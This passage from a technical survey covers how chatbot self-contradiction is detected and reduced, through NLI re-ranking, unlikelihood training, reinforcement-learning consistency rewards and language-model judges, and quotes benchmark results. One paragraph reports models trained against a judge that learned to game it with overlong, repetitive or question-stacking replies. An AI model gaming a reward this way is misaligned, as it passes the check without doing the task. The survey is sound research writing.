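With top-k sampling, re-ranking cut the number of replies the detector flagged as contradictory from 32 to 2, or by 94%. The number flagged by humans fell from 53 to 30, or by 43%. So re-ranking helped, but much less by the human count than by the detector's. Nie and colleagues expected this and call the detector's figures over-optimistic, because the same detector both chose the replies and assessed them.

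Re-ranking selects candidates with low contradiction scores, but a score can be low because the candidate is consistent or because the detector missed its contradiction. Without re-ranking, the detector missed at least 21 of the 53 contradictions that people found; with re-ranking, it missed at least 28 of 30. Re-ranking had removed the contradictions the detector could catch, so the detector was almost useless for measuring the ones that remained. A developer who re-ranks with a detector needs people, or a detector with different weaknesses, to measure the result.

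Re-ranking worked best on the clearest contradictions, those that all three human judges agreed on. With top-k sampling, the count of these fell from 34 to 10, a statistically significant improvement (p = 0.023). When only two judges had to agree, the improvement narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance (p = 0.051).

The human figures also depend on how the bot produces its candidates. Beam search with re-ranking did no better than sample-and-rank, which doesn't use a detector. The ten replies from beam search were often slight rephrasings of each other, so when one contradicted the conversation, most of the others did too. Beam search had also produced the original 76 errors, so almost any other method was likely to look better at those points.

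### Replies that were already consistent

A deployed chatbot would have to re-rank at every turn, even though most of its replies would be consistent without it. An earlier version of the paper by Nie and colleagues reports lower figures on a mixed set, which the published version describes as the same 76 replies plus 100 that people had not found contradictory. With top-k sampling, re-ranking reduced the share of replies the detector flagged from 29.0% to 1.1%, but the share people judged contradictory fell only from 31.8% to 25.6%. Nie and colleagues explain that there is little to improve when many of the replies are already consistent.

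Comparing the two sets of results suggests a further reason. The human percentages for the mixed set fit a count by share of votes rather than by majority. Counted that way, the 76 replies contained about 50 contradictions before re-ranking and 30 afterwards, while the whole set of 176 contained 56 and 45. The other 100 therefore went from about 6 contradictions to about 15. Part of this increase may be chance because the numbers are small, but it also appears under both other ways of counting votes.

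If the effect is real, re-ranking every reply could add more contradictions than it removes. It removed about 26 contradictions per 100 replies at the difficult points and added about 9 per 100 elsewhere, so it would reduce the total only if more than a quarter of the replies came at difficult points. In the raw logs, far fewer than a quarter of the replies are contradictory. Re-ranking may add contradictions because choosing the lowest score among 40 samples favours unusual replies over probable ones. A safer rule would keep the first choice unless its score exceeded the threshold. The formula of Welleck and colleagues is close to this rule, because it changes nothing when the NLI model predicts no contradiction.

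### When every candidate contradicts

Even a perfect detector can't choose a consistent reply from a list that has none. Sato, Akama and colleagues (2022), in *N-best Response-based Analysis of Contradiction-awareness in Neural Response Generation Models*, measured how often this happens. They turned NLI pairs into short conversations in which the chatbot makes a statement and the user asks a yes-or-no question about it. If the bot has said it is in North Carolina, for example, the user may ask, "Aren't you in South Carolina?" A classifier then decided whether each candidate answer meant yes or no, and so whether it contradicted the statement.

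Certainty is the share of lists with at least one consistent candidate, and Variety is the average share of consistent candidates within those lists. On questions where the right answer was no, the largest BlenderBot tested had a Certainty of 76.8% using beam search with ten candidates, so nearly a quarter of its lists contained only contradictions. Even the best model, a version of Microsoft's DialoGPT, had no consistent candidate in about 8% of its lists.

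These are high failure rates for questions with only two possible answers. Ten independent coin flips would include at least one correct answer 99.9% of the time. Beam search does worse because its candidates resemble one another. Using 40 candidates raised one DialoGPT model's Certainty to 100% but lowered its Variety on these questions to 58%. Random sampling gave BlenderBot a Certainty of 99.4% and a Variety of 46.2%, slightly below chance. A perfect detector could work with such lists, but a real one has to reject more than half of the candidates without error, and the consistent ones may not be good replies in other respects.

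### Training the chatbot to avoid contradictions

Instead of filtering candidates, a developer can train the chatbot to produce fewer contradictions. Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, did this with the labels of Dialogue NLI, without using a detector's score. They used entailment and neutral pairs as examples of good replies and contradictions as examples of what not to say.

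Ordinary training raises the probability of each token in a good reply. For a contradictory reply with tokens $y_t$ after context $x$, unlikelihood training adds the opposite penalty:

$$L_{\text{UL}} = -\sum_t \log\left(1 - p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right)$$

The total loss is $L = L_{\text{MLE}} + \alpha L_{\text{UL}}$, where $L_{\text{MLE}}$ is the ordinary loss on good replies and $\alpha$ weights the penalty $L_{\text{UL}}$. A token with probability 0.9 adds 2.3 to the penalty, and one with probability 0.1 adds only 0.11, so training mainly reduces the contradictions that the model was most likely to produce.

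Before this training, the model assigned higher probability to contradictions than to many good replies. Its perplexity, which is higher for text it predicts less well, averaged 12.5 for contradictory replies and 36.7 for neutral ones. Contradictions often reuse most of the words of the earlier statement, which makes them easy to predict. When Li and colleagues compared a neutral reply with a contradictory one, the neutral reply had the lower perplexity only 18% of the time. Unlikelihood training raised this to 78%. It also raised the perplexity of contradictions to 248.9, while perplexity on ordinary conversation rose only from 11.4 to 11.9.

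The trained model gave "I love running" a perplexity of 226.9 after a speaker said they did not like running, but 3.1 after a speaker said they did, so it had not simply learned to avoid certain phrases.

As Nie and colleagues point out, these tests measured the probability of given sentences, not how often the chatbot contradicted itself in its own replies. Sato and colleagues later provided some of the missing evidence with BlenderBot. The table shows their results for questions where the right answer was no. The last column, Certainty times Variety, is the share of all candidates that were consistent.

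| Training and generation | Certainty | Variety | Consistent share of all candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training, beam search | 76.8% | 73.7% | 57% |
| No extra training, random sampling | 99.4% | 46.2% | 46% |
| Good examples only ($\alpha = 0$) | 99.6% | 75.9% | 76% |
| Unlikelihood, $\alpha = 1$ | 90.0% | 93.8% | 84% |
| Unlikelihood, $\alpha = 10$ | 93.7% | 96.8% | 91% |

The last three rows can be compared fairly because they share the same training setup. Unlikelihood training made the typical candidate more consistent, but it also left more lists with no consistent candidate, apparently because the candidates agreed with one another more. On questions where the right answer was yes, the consistent share rose from 41% at $\alpha = 0$ to 88% at $\alpha = 10$. According to *MoCoRP*, other researchers later applied unlikelihood training in a system called BoB, using NLI data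 that did not come from dialogue.

### Rewards and filters since 2025

Recent systems more often use a consistency score as a reward in reinforcement learning, which makes a model's highly rated replies more probable. *LLM should think and action as a human* (2025) describes a reward model similar to the two-label pair classifier. The reward model is a small language model, such as Llama-3-8B, whose output layer is replaced with one with two outputs. It is trained on pairs of sentences labelled as consistent or not.

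Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, use a language model as the judge. Their aim is to make simulated patients, students and conversation partners keep to their roles, since a simulated patient with depression may otherwise be "cured" after a single turn. One of their measures is the utterance-based method in another form:

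$$C_{\text{line-to-line}} = \frac{1}{T-1} \sum_{t=2}^{T} \min_{i<t} J(r_i, r_t)$$

Here $r_1, \dots, r_T$ are the simulated speaker's lines, and the judge $J$ returns 1 for a consistent pair and 0 for an inconsistent one. Taking the minimum of a consistency score is equivalent to taking the maximum of a contradiction score.

For training, Abdulhai and colleagues rewarded only consistency between each line and the assigned persona. That score rose by 58.5% in open-ended conversation, 20.6% in teaching and 37.6% in mental health. But the model had been trained to increase that same score. This is a stronger form of the BlenderBot problem, because the judge now shapes the replies as well as choosing among them. They report that human ratings of ten conversations support the gains, but give no figures comparable to the automatic ones. They also acknowledge that the reward may penalise justified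 changes, such as a patient who gradually feels better.

Experiments with other rewards suggest what could go wrong if a chatbot were rewarded for avoiding contradictions. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), models trained against a small language-model judge learned to write overlong replies, reaffirm details of the conversation unnecessarily and repeat recent turns word for word. Filters and a length reward stopped some of these tricks but led to new ones. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) found that training over whole conversations does not prevent such behaviour, including stacking several questions in a reply. Neither experiment rewarded the absence of contradiction, but that reward would be especially easy to exploit with repetition and questions, because an exact repetition can't contradict the original and a question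 usually makes no claim.

*Improving Multi-turn Dialogue Consistency with Self-Recall Thinking* (2026) does not use a learned reward. Its model first identifies the earlier turns that its answer depends on. Rules then check these turns against annotations, adding reward for necessary turns and subtracting it for unnecessary ones. A separate part of the reward depends on how the answer compares with a reference answer, so a vague reply would score badly. However, the method needs annotated conversations for training.

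Other systems use NLI scores to check generated text against material other than the chatbot's past replies. *Self-Correcting RAG* (2026), which answers questions from retrieved documents, scores each sentence of an answer against every piece of evidence and keeps the highest score. Each score is a weighted sum of the three NLI probabilities, with a severe penalty for contradiction. Because only the highest score counts, one neutral passage can cancel the penalty from a passage that contradicts the sentence. A reward meant to discourage self-contradiction would have to keep the lowest score instead.

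*BiCon-Gate* uses its scores as a filter. The system rewrites a casual reply in plainer language for fact-checking, and the gate accepts or rejects the rewrite based on the contradiction score, the lower of the entailment probabilities in the two directions, and the similarity of the wording. A false alarm loses only one rewrite, because the original reply is still available.

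## Language models as judges of contradiction

A general language model can check for contradictions without the specialised training described so far. A developer puts the conversation into a prompt and asks whether the last reply conflicts with anything the chatbot said earlier. The answer is usually still yes or no, so entailment and neutral still share one label. But the model can read the whole conversation at once, including the user's questions, instead of one pair of utterances at a time.

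A language model judge also returns text, whereas a classifier returns a probability. The judge can name the conflicting statements and explain the conflict, but a simple "yes" gives a developer no threshold to adjust. Some developers therefore also prompt the judge for a confidence score, which may be as unreliable as a classifier's.

### Detecting, explaining and correcting

Wen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Red Teaming Language Models for Processing Contradictory Dialogues*, made detection the first of three steps. A language model answers yes or no to whether a conversation contains a contradiction, then explains the contradiction if there is one. A model then rewrites the conversation to remove it. In one example, a chatbot says it can't eat spicy food and later says it eats spicy food every day, and a good explanation has to mention both statements.

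Wen and colleagues used ChatGPT to write 6,130 contradictory conversations, each with an explanation, and took about as many consistent ones from two existing collections. They tested small open models before and after fine-tuning on this data. They counted a model's explanation as satisfactory if it scored high enough on an automatic measure of similarity to the reference explanation, with a cut-off based on 200 human judgements.

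| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Satisfactory explanations before | Satisfactory explanations after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63.8% | 97.4% | 10.6% | 86.6% |
| Vicuna 7B | 64.1% | 96.7% | 16.4% | 83.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 33.6% | 95.2% | 32.5% | 87.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 49.9% | 96.9% | 23.6% | 79.5% |

Always answering "no" would have scored 52.7%. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3 found 96% of the contradictions, but only because it also answered "yes" to about nine in ten consistent conversations.

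The accuracies after fine-tuning are probably too high. ChatGPT wrote all the contradictory conversations and none of the consistent ones, so a model could do well by recognising ChatGPT's style. DECODE has the same weakness in its last utterances, but here it affects entire conversations. The lower scores of the encoders BERT and RoBERTa (67.4% and 68.3%) don't clearly show that language models are better, because the paper's main text doesn't describe how Wen and colleagues trained the encoders. An encoder trained on the same conversations could also have learned to recognise ChatGPT's style.

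The explanations are better evidence, because a model can't work out from style alone which statements conflict. They also helped the models correct contradictions. Before rewriting, the detector found contradictions in 49.3% of the conversations. The fine-tuned models reduced this to between 5.1% and 7.8% without explanations and to between 3.9% and 5.2% with them. The detector was the fine-tuned Mistral model, so these figures leave out any contradiction it couldn't recognise. The re-ranking experiments with BlenderBot had the same limitation.

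Wen and colleagues allow a rewrite to change the earlier statement, the later one or both, but a live chatbot can change only the reply it hasn't sent yet. Wen and colleagues also acknowledge that explaining and rewriting takes a lot of resources in real conversations.

### Checking one claim at a time

*VISTA* was designed for assistants that answer from retrieved documents. It checks each reply in three steps, so the language model does a series of smaller tasks instead of giving one verdict.

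The model first splits the reply into separate claims, using the earlier conversation to work out what pronouns refer to. It also lists the reply's presuppositions. "I didn't know that embroidery is a needlework technique" becomes two claims, one about embroidery and one about what the assistant didn't know. The model then checks each claim against the retrieved document and a list of claims from earlier turns. If neither supports the claim, a third step records why.

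| Label | When it applies | Kept for later turns? |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | The document or an earlier claim supports it | Yes |
| Out of scope | It is an opinion or a personal experience, such as a favourite painter | Yes |
| Contradicted | The document or an earlier claim rules it out | No |
| Lacking evidence | It could be true, but nothing supports it | No |
| Abstention | The assistant says that it doesn't know or declines to answer | No |

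This system separates the cases that a two-label detector merges. Only the third label matters for detecting self-contradiction, and the other four count as non-contradiction.

The system keeps personal claims so that it can compare a chatbot's statements about itself, which no document could verify. It leaves out contradicted claims, so the first version of a claim stays on the list. If a chatbot without a document corrected an earlier mistake about itself, the system could flag the correction and flag it again whenever the chatbot repeated it.

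On four collections of document-based conversations, *VISTA* usually beat both a plain judge and an older method that checks claims without the conversation. With GPT-5, it correctly classified 87.2% of the replies in one collection, compared with 70.0% for the plain judge. But these collections are a weak test of detecting contradictions, because three annotators who labelled 888 claims from them found only eight that were contradicted.

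### Results on chatbots' contradictions

The researchers therefore also tested *VISTA* on 250 contradictory and 250 consistent conversations from Sato and colleagues' collection of chatbot replies. They compared three methods. The first was *VISTA* in its usual form, which doesn't use the conversation after splitting the reply into claims. The second added the full conversation to the later steps, and the third was a plain judge that read the conversation and gave one verdict.

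| Model | F1, claims only | F1, claims and conversation | F1, plain judge | Accuracy, claims and conversation | Accuracy, plain judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24.9 | 86.1 | 89.1 | 86.0% | 89.4% |
| GPT-4o | 72.7 | 82.0 | 74.5 | 81.8% | 78.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 34.6 | 72.7 | 65.0 | 77.0% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 60.6 | 74.6 | 71.2 | 73.6% | 69.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6 | 42.7 | 67.0 | 58.2% | 53.4% |

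Without the conversation, Llama 3.1 found two of the 250 contradictions, for an F1 of 1.6. Adding the conversation raised its F1 to 42.7. GPT-5 gained even more, although it is a much stronger model. One possible reason is that a careful reader of two isolated claims sees ways for both to be true. For example, "The assistant's brother lives in the city" and "The assistant's brother lives out of town" could both be true if the assistant had two brothers, but the conversation shows that there is only one.

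*VISTA* with the conversation beat the plain judge on four of the five models by accuracy, but on only three by F1. The two counts differ because of Llama 3.1, whose plain judge flagged nearly every conversation. That judge's F1 was almost exactly 66.7, the score it would get by answering "yes" every time. On GPT-5, the strongest model in the test, the plain judge was better by both measures. On each model, the accuracy gap was 17 to 25 of the 500 conversations.

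The list of earlier claims helped weaker models most. Removing it while keeping the conversation reduced DeepSeek's F1 from 72.7 to 50.0 and Llama's from 42.7 to 19.1, but GPT-5's only from 86.1 to 85.1. A separate list adds little if a model can find the relevant earlier statement itself.

Precision would be lower in practice, where contradictions are rarer than in this balanced test. GPT-5's plain judge caught 217 of the 250 contradictions and wrongly flagged 20 of the 250 consistent conversations (8%). If 7.4% of replies were contradictory, as estimated for the raw DECODE logs, the same error rates would give a precision of about 46%. This estimate is probably too low, because Sato and colleagues used a detector to choose replies that looked contradictory, and ordinary replies should cause fewer false alarms.

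Shil and Samui object to language-model judges for other reasons. A judge's verdict can change from one run to the next, and nothing proves that the judge compared the two turns. Their rule-based system reports the two conflicting facts and the rule that detected the conflict. In one example, a negation rule detects the conflict when an assistant says that skipping breakfast slows metabolism and later says that it has no effect on metabolic rate.

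Such a report is easy to check, but the rules also produce errors. Earlier in the same example, the assistant adds that carbohydrates are a preferred source of fuel, which doesn't contradict anything. The rules give this turn a coherence score of 0.55. The paper treats any score below 0.60 as a confirmed contradiction, so the turn should fail, but the paper describes it as passing.

### Shifted qualifiers and misleading changes

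Tang and colleagues create subtle contradictions by shifting a qualifier, and plant each one in one of two conversations about the same document. A judge has to choose the better conversation, find the flawed turn and identify which of seven kinds of flaw it contains. It gets credit only if all three answers are right.

The planted contradictions distinguished well between the judges. The 21 judges were all right or all wrong on only two of the 96 that passed the automatic checks, compared with 52 of 156 fabricated answers, another of the seven flaws. After further filtering, the benchmark contains 88 self-contradictions among 652 pairs of conversations.

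Tang and colleagues rate the judges on the Elo scale, as in chess. A judge with a 400-point lead over another has ten times the odds of getting a given pair right. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 1,959 points, followed by GPT-5.5 with 1,867, and the small open model gpt-oss-20b came last with 762. The ratings cover all seven flaws, so they don't measure contradiction detection alone.

Weak judges often labelled self-contradictions as evasion (avoiding the point). They may have detected a flaw, but a detector that only reports contradictions would have missed these cases. The best judge showed no such bias, and the share of its answers naming each kind of flaw was within two percentage points of the true share.

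A model's general ability did not reliably predict its rank. Claude Opus 4.7 came eleventh, behind the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6, and four rewritten prompts did not close the gap. Tang and colleagues attribute this to Opus reasoning too little before answering. It averaged 549 tokens per comparison, compared with 1,723 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A model also has an advantage when it judges conversations it generated. GPT-5.5 generated the original conversations and ranked second. When Opus 4.7 generated a new set, GPT-5.5 fell to seventh and Opus rose to third, while the order of the other 19 judges barely changed. A developer who uses one model as both chatbot and judge should therefore check some of its verdicts with another judge.

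This test is easier than real use in one respect, because the judge has to pick the worse of two conversations, while a deployed judge sees only one. When Tang and colleagues had the judges score each conversation separately from 1 to 10, the ranking was similar, with a correlation of 0.81.

Judges can also mistake other changes for contradictions. *TWIST* (2026), a benchmark for memory in conversation, includes hard negatives, which resemble contradictions but are consistent. Models that received relevant passages from memory caught 76% to 97% of blatant contradictions. On the hard negatives, Claude and Gemini models were right 74% to 84% of the time. GPT-4o was right 57% of the time with retrieved passages and only 37% with the full context. More context greatly improved detection in *VISTA*, but it can evidently also give a model more to misinterpret.

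Systems were also weak at finding the right evidence. They identified the conflicting statement correctly in 44% to 59% of cases when they had to retrieve it, and in 97% to 100% when they were given the right evidence. The main difficulty in a long history may therefore be finding the earlier statement rather than recognising the conflict.

### Noticing a conflict without being asked

In the tests so far, the judge is prompted to look for problems. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026) tests what happens when a question rests on contradictory premises and the model gets no warning in the prompt. It uses sets of logical rules rather than conversations. In a typical set, $X_0$ implies $X_1$, $X_1$ implies $X_2$, and so on up to $X_5$, but the premises also include that $X_0$ is true and $X_2$ is false. The model must then label $X_5$ True, False or Indeterminate.

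The first two rules make $X_2$ true, so the premises conflict, and the benchmark counts only Indeterminate as correct. Of the seven instruction-tuned models, the five small ones and one with 27 billion parameters scored zero, while one with 24 billion gave one correct answer in 320. All seven had followed consistent chains of 128 steps without a mistake, so long deductions were not the difficulty. Nine reasoning-tuned models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, scored between 7.5% and 72.5%.

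These models may still be able to recognise a contradiction despite the zeros. The prompt has no instruction to answer Indeterminate when premises conflict, and True is a defensible answer, because in classical logic anything follows from contradictory premises. The instruction-tuned models also had at most 128 output tokens, while most of the reasoning-tuned ones had thousands. Islam and colleagues tested no frontier models, so their results don't show how well the strongest judges would do.

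Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison with real requests, but the conflicts were in what the user said. They gave 16 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, 60 of the implicit conflicts from their benchmark. The models recognised an average of 20% of the conflicts when they simply replied to the user, and 25% when they had to classify the message.

Asking directly didn't help every model. Claude Opus 4.8 improved from 28% to 40%, while GPT-5.5 fell from 30% to 12%. Models that missed a conflict had usually also failed to identify the two requirements that caused it. This is a reason to ask a judge for the conflicting statements as well as a verdict, as Wen and colleagues do.

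### Accuracy against pair classifiers

No published test seems to compare current frontier judges with a RoBERTa detector on the same chatbot conversations. The nearest comparison combines two separate experiments on the Sato collection. A RoBERTa detector trained on other chatbots' replies from that collection averaged 74.9% accuracy. The plain judges in *VISTA* scored 89.4% with GPT-5, 78.2% with GPT-4o and 72.0% with DeepSeek-V3. The experiments used different samples, so small differences mean little, but GPT-5's lead of about 14 points is probably real.

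The judges also had no training on replies of this kind. RoBERTa scored only about 60% without such training, so a developer who lacks suitable training data has more reason to use a judge.

*LegalWiz* (Mantravadi, Dalmia and colleagues, 2025) directly compared an NLI classifier with GPT-4o, but on generated legal documents. Both were given the same pairs of sentences, so GPT-4o had no extra context. The classifier was BART, trained on MNLI and not adapted to legal text. A third method combined their verdicts and, when the two disagreed, used the one with the higher confidence.

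| Method | Contradictions found, of 38 | False alarms, of 62 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI classifier | 31 | 52 | 51.2 |
| GPT-4o | 29 | 10 | 75.3 |
| Combined | 34 | 4 | 89.5 |

The counts are calculated from the published percentages for the 100 pairs within a single document. GPT-4o found slightly fewer contradictions than the classifier, so it did better only because it raised fewer false alarms. The combined method did better than either, which suggests the two models made different mistakes.

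Mantravadi and colleagues built the test set mainly from pairs that at least one method had flagged. This makes the classifier's false alarms look more common than they would be among ordinary sentence pairs, and it leaves out contradictions that every method missed, except those the researchers planted. The set has only 38 contradictions, so a difference of two or three could easily be due to chance.

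### Speed, cost and using both

A pair classifier runs much faster than a language model judge. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (2026) compared a fine-tuned RoBERTa with a prompted language model on recognising what a user wants, a different task that also assigns a label to a short text. RoBERTa answered about 1,000 times faster. The gap would be smaller for the utterance-based method, which would be about 50 times faster than a single call to the judge if it compared 20 earlier utterances one at a time.

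Splitting replies into claims takes even longer. *VISTA* takes between 10 seconds and 3 minutes to check one conversation, depending on the model. That is fast enough for evaluating a chatbot overnight, but too slow for checking a reply while the user waits.

Judge models vary widely in price. In tests by Tang and colleagues, the open model Gemma 4 31B cost $0.0023 per comparison, less than a tenth of the price of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemma scored 264 Elo points lower, so Gemini's odds of judging a given pair correctly were about 4.6 times as high.

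A developer can reduce the cost by using the classifier to filter the judge's input. Mantravadi and colleagues do this when searching documents. They first select sentences on similar subjects, then send GPT-4o only the pairs that the NLI model labels as contradictions or classifies with low confidence.

If a judge with GPT-5's error rates on the Sato collection checked only the replies in the DECODE logs that the RoBERTa detector had flagged, it would keep about 246 of the 283 contradictions and 72 of the 899 false alarms. Precision would rise from 24% to about 77%. The Sato error rates are fairly suitable for this estimate because a DECODE detector had also flagged the replies in that collection as contradictory.

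The combination would still find only about 65% of all contradictions, because the judge checks only the replies that the classifier flags. Lowering the classifier's threshold would recover some of the missed contradictions, but the judge would have to check more replies.
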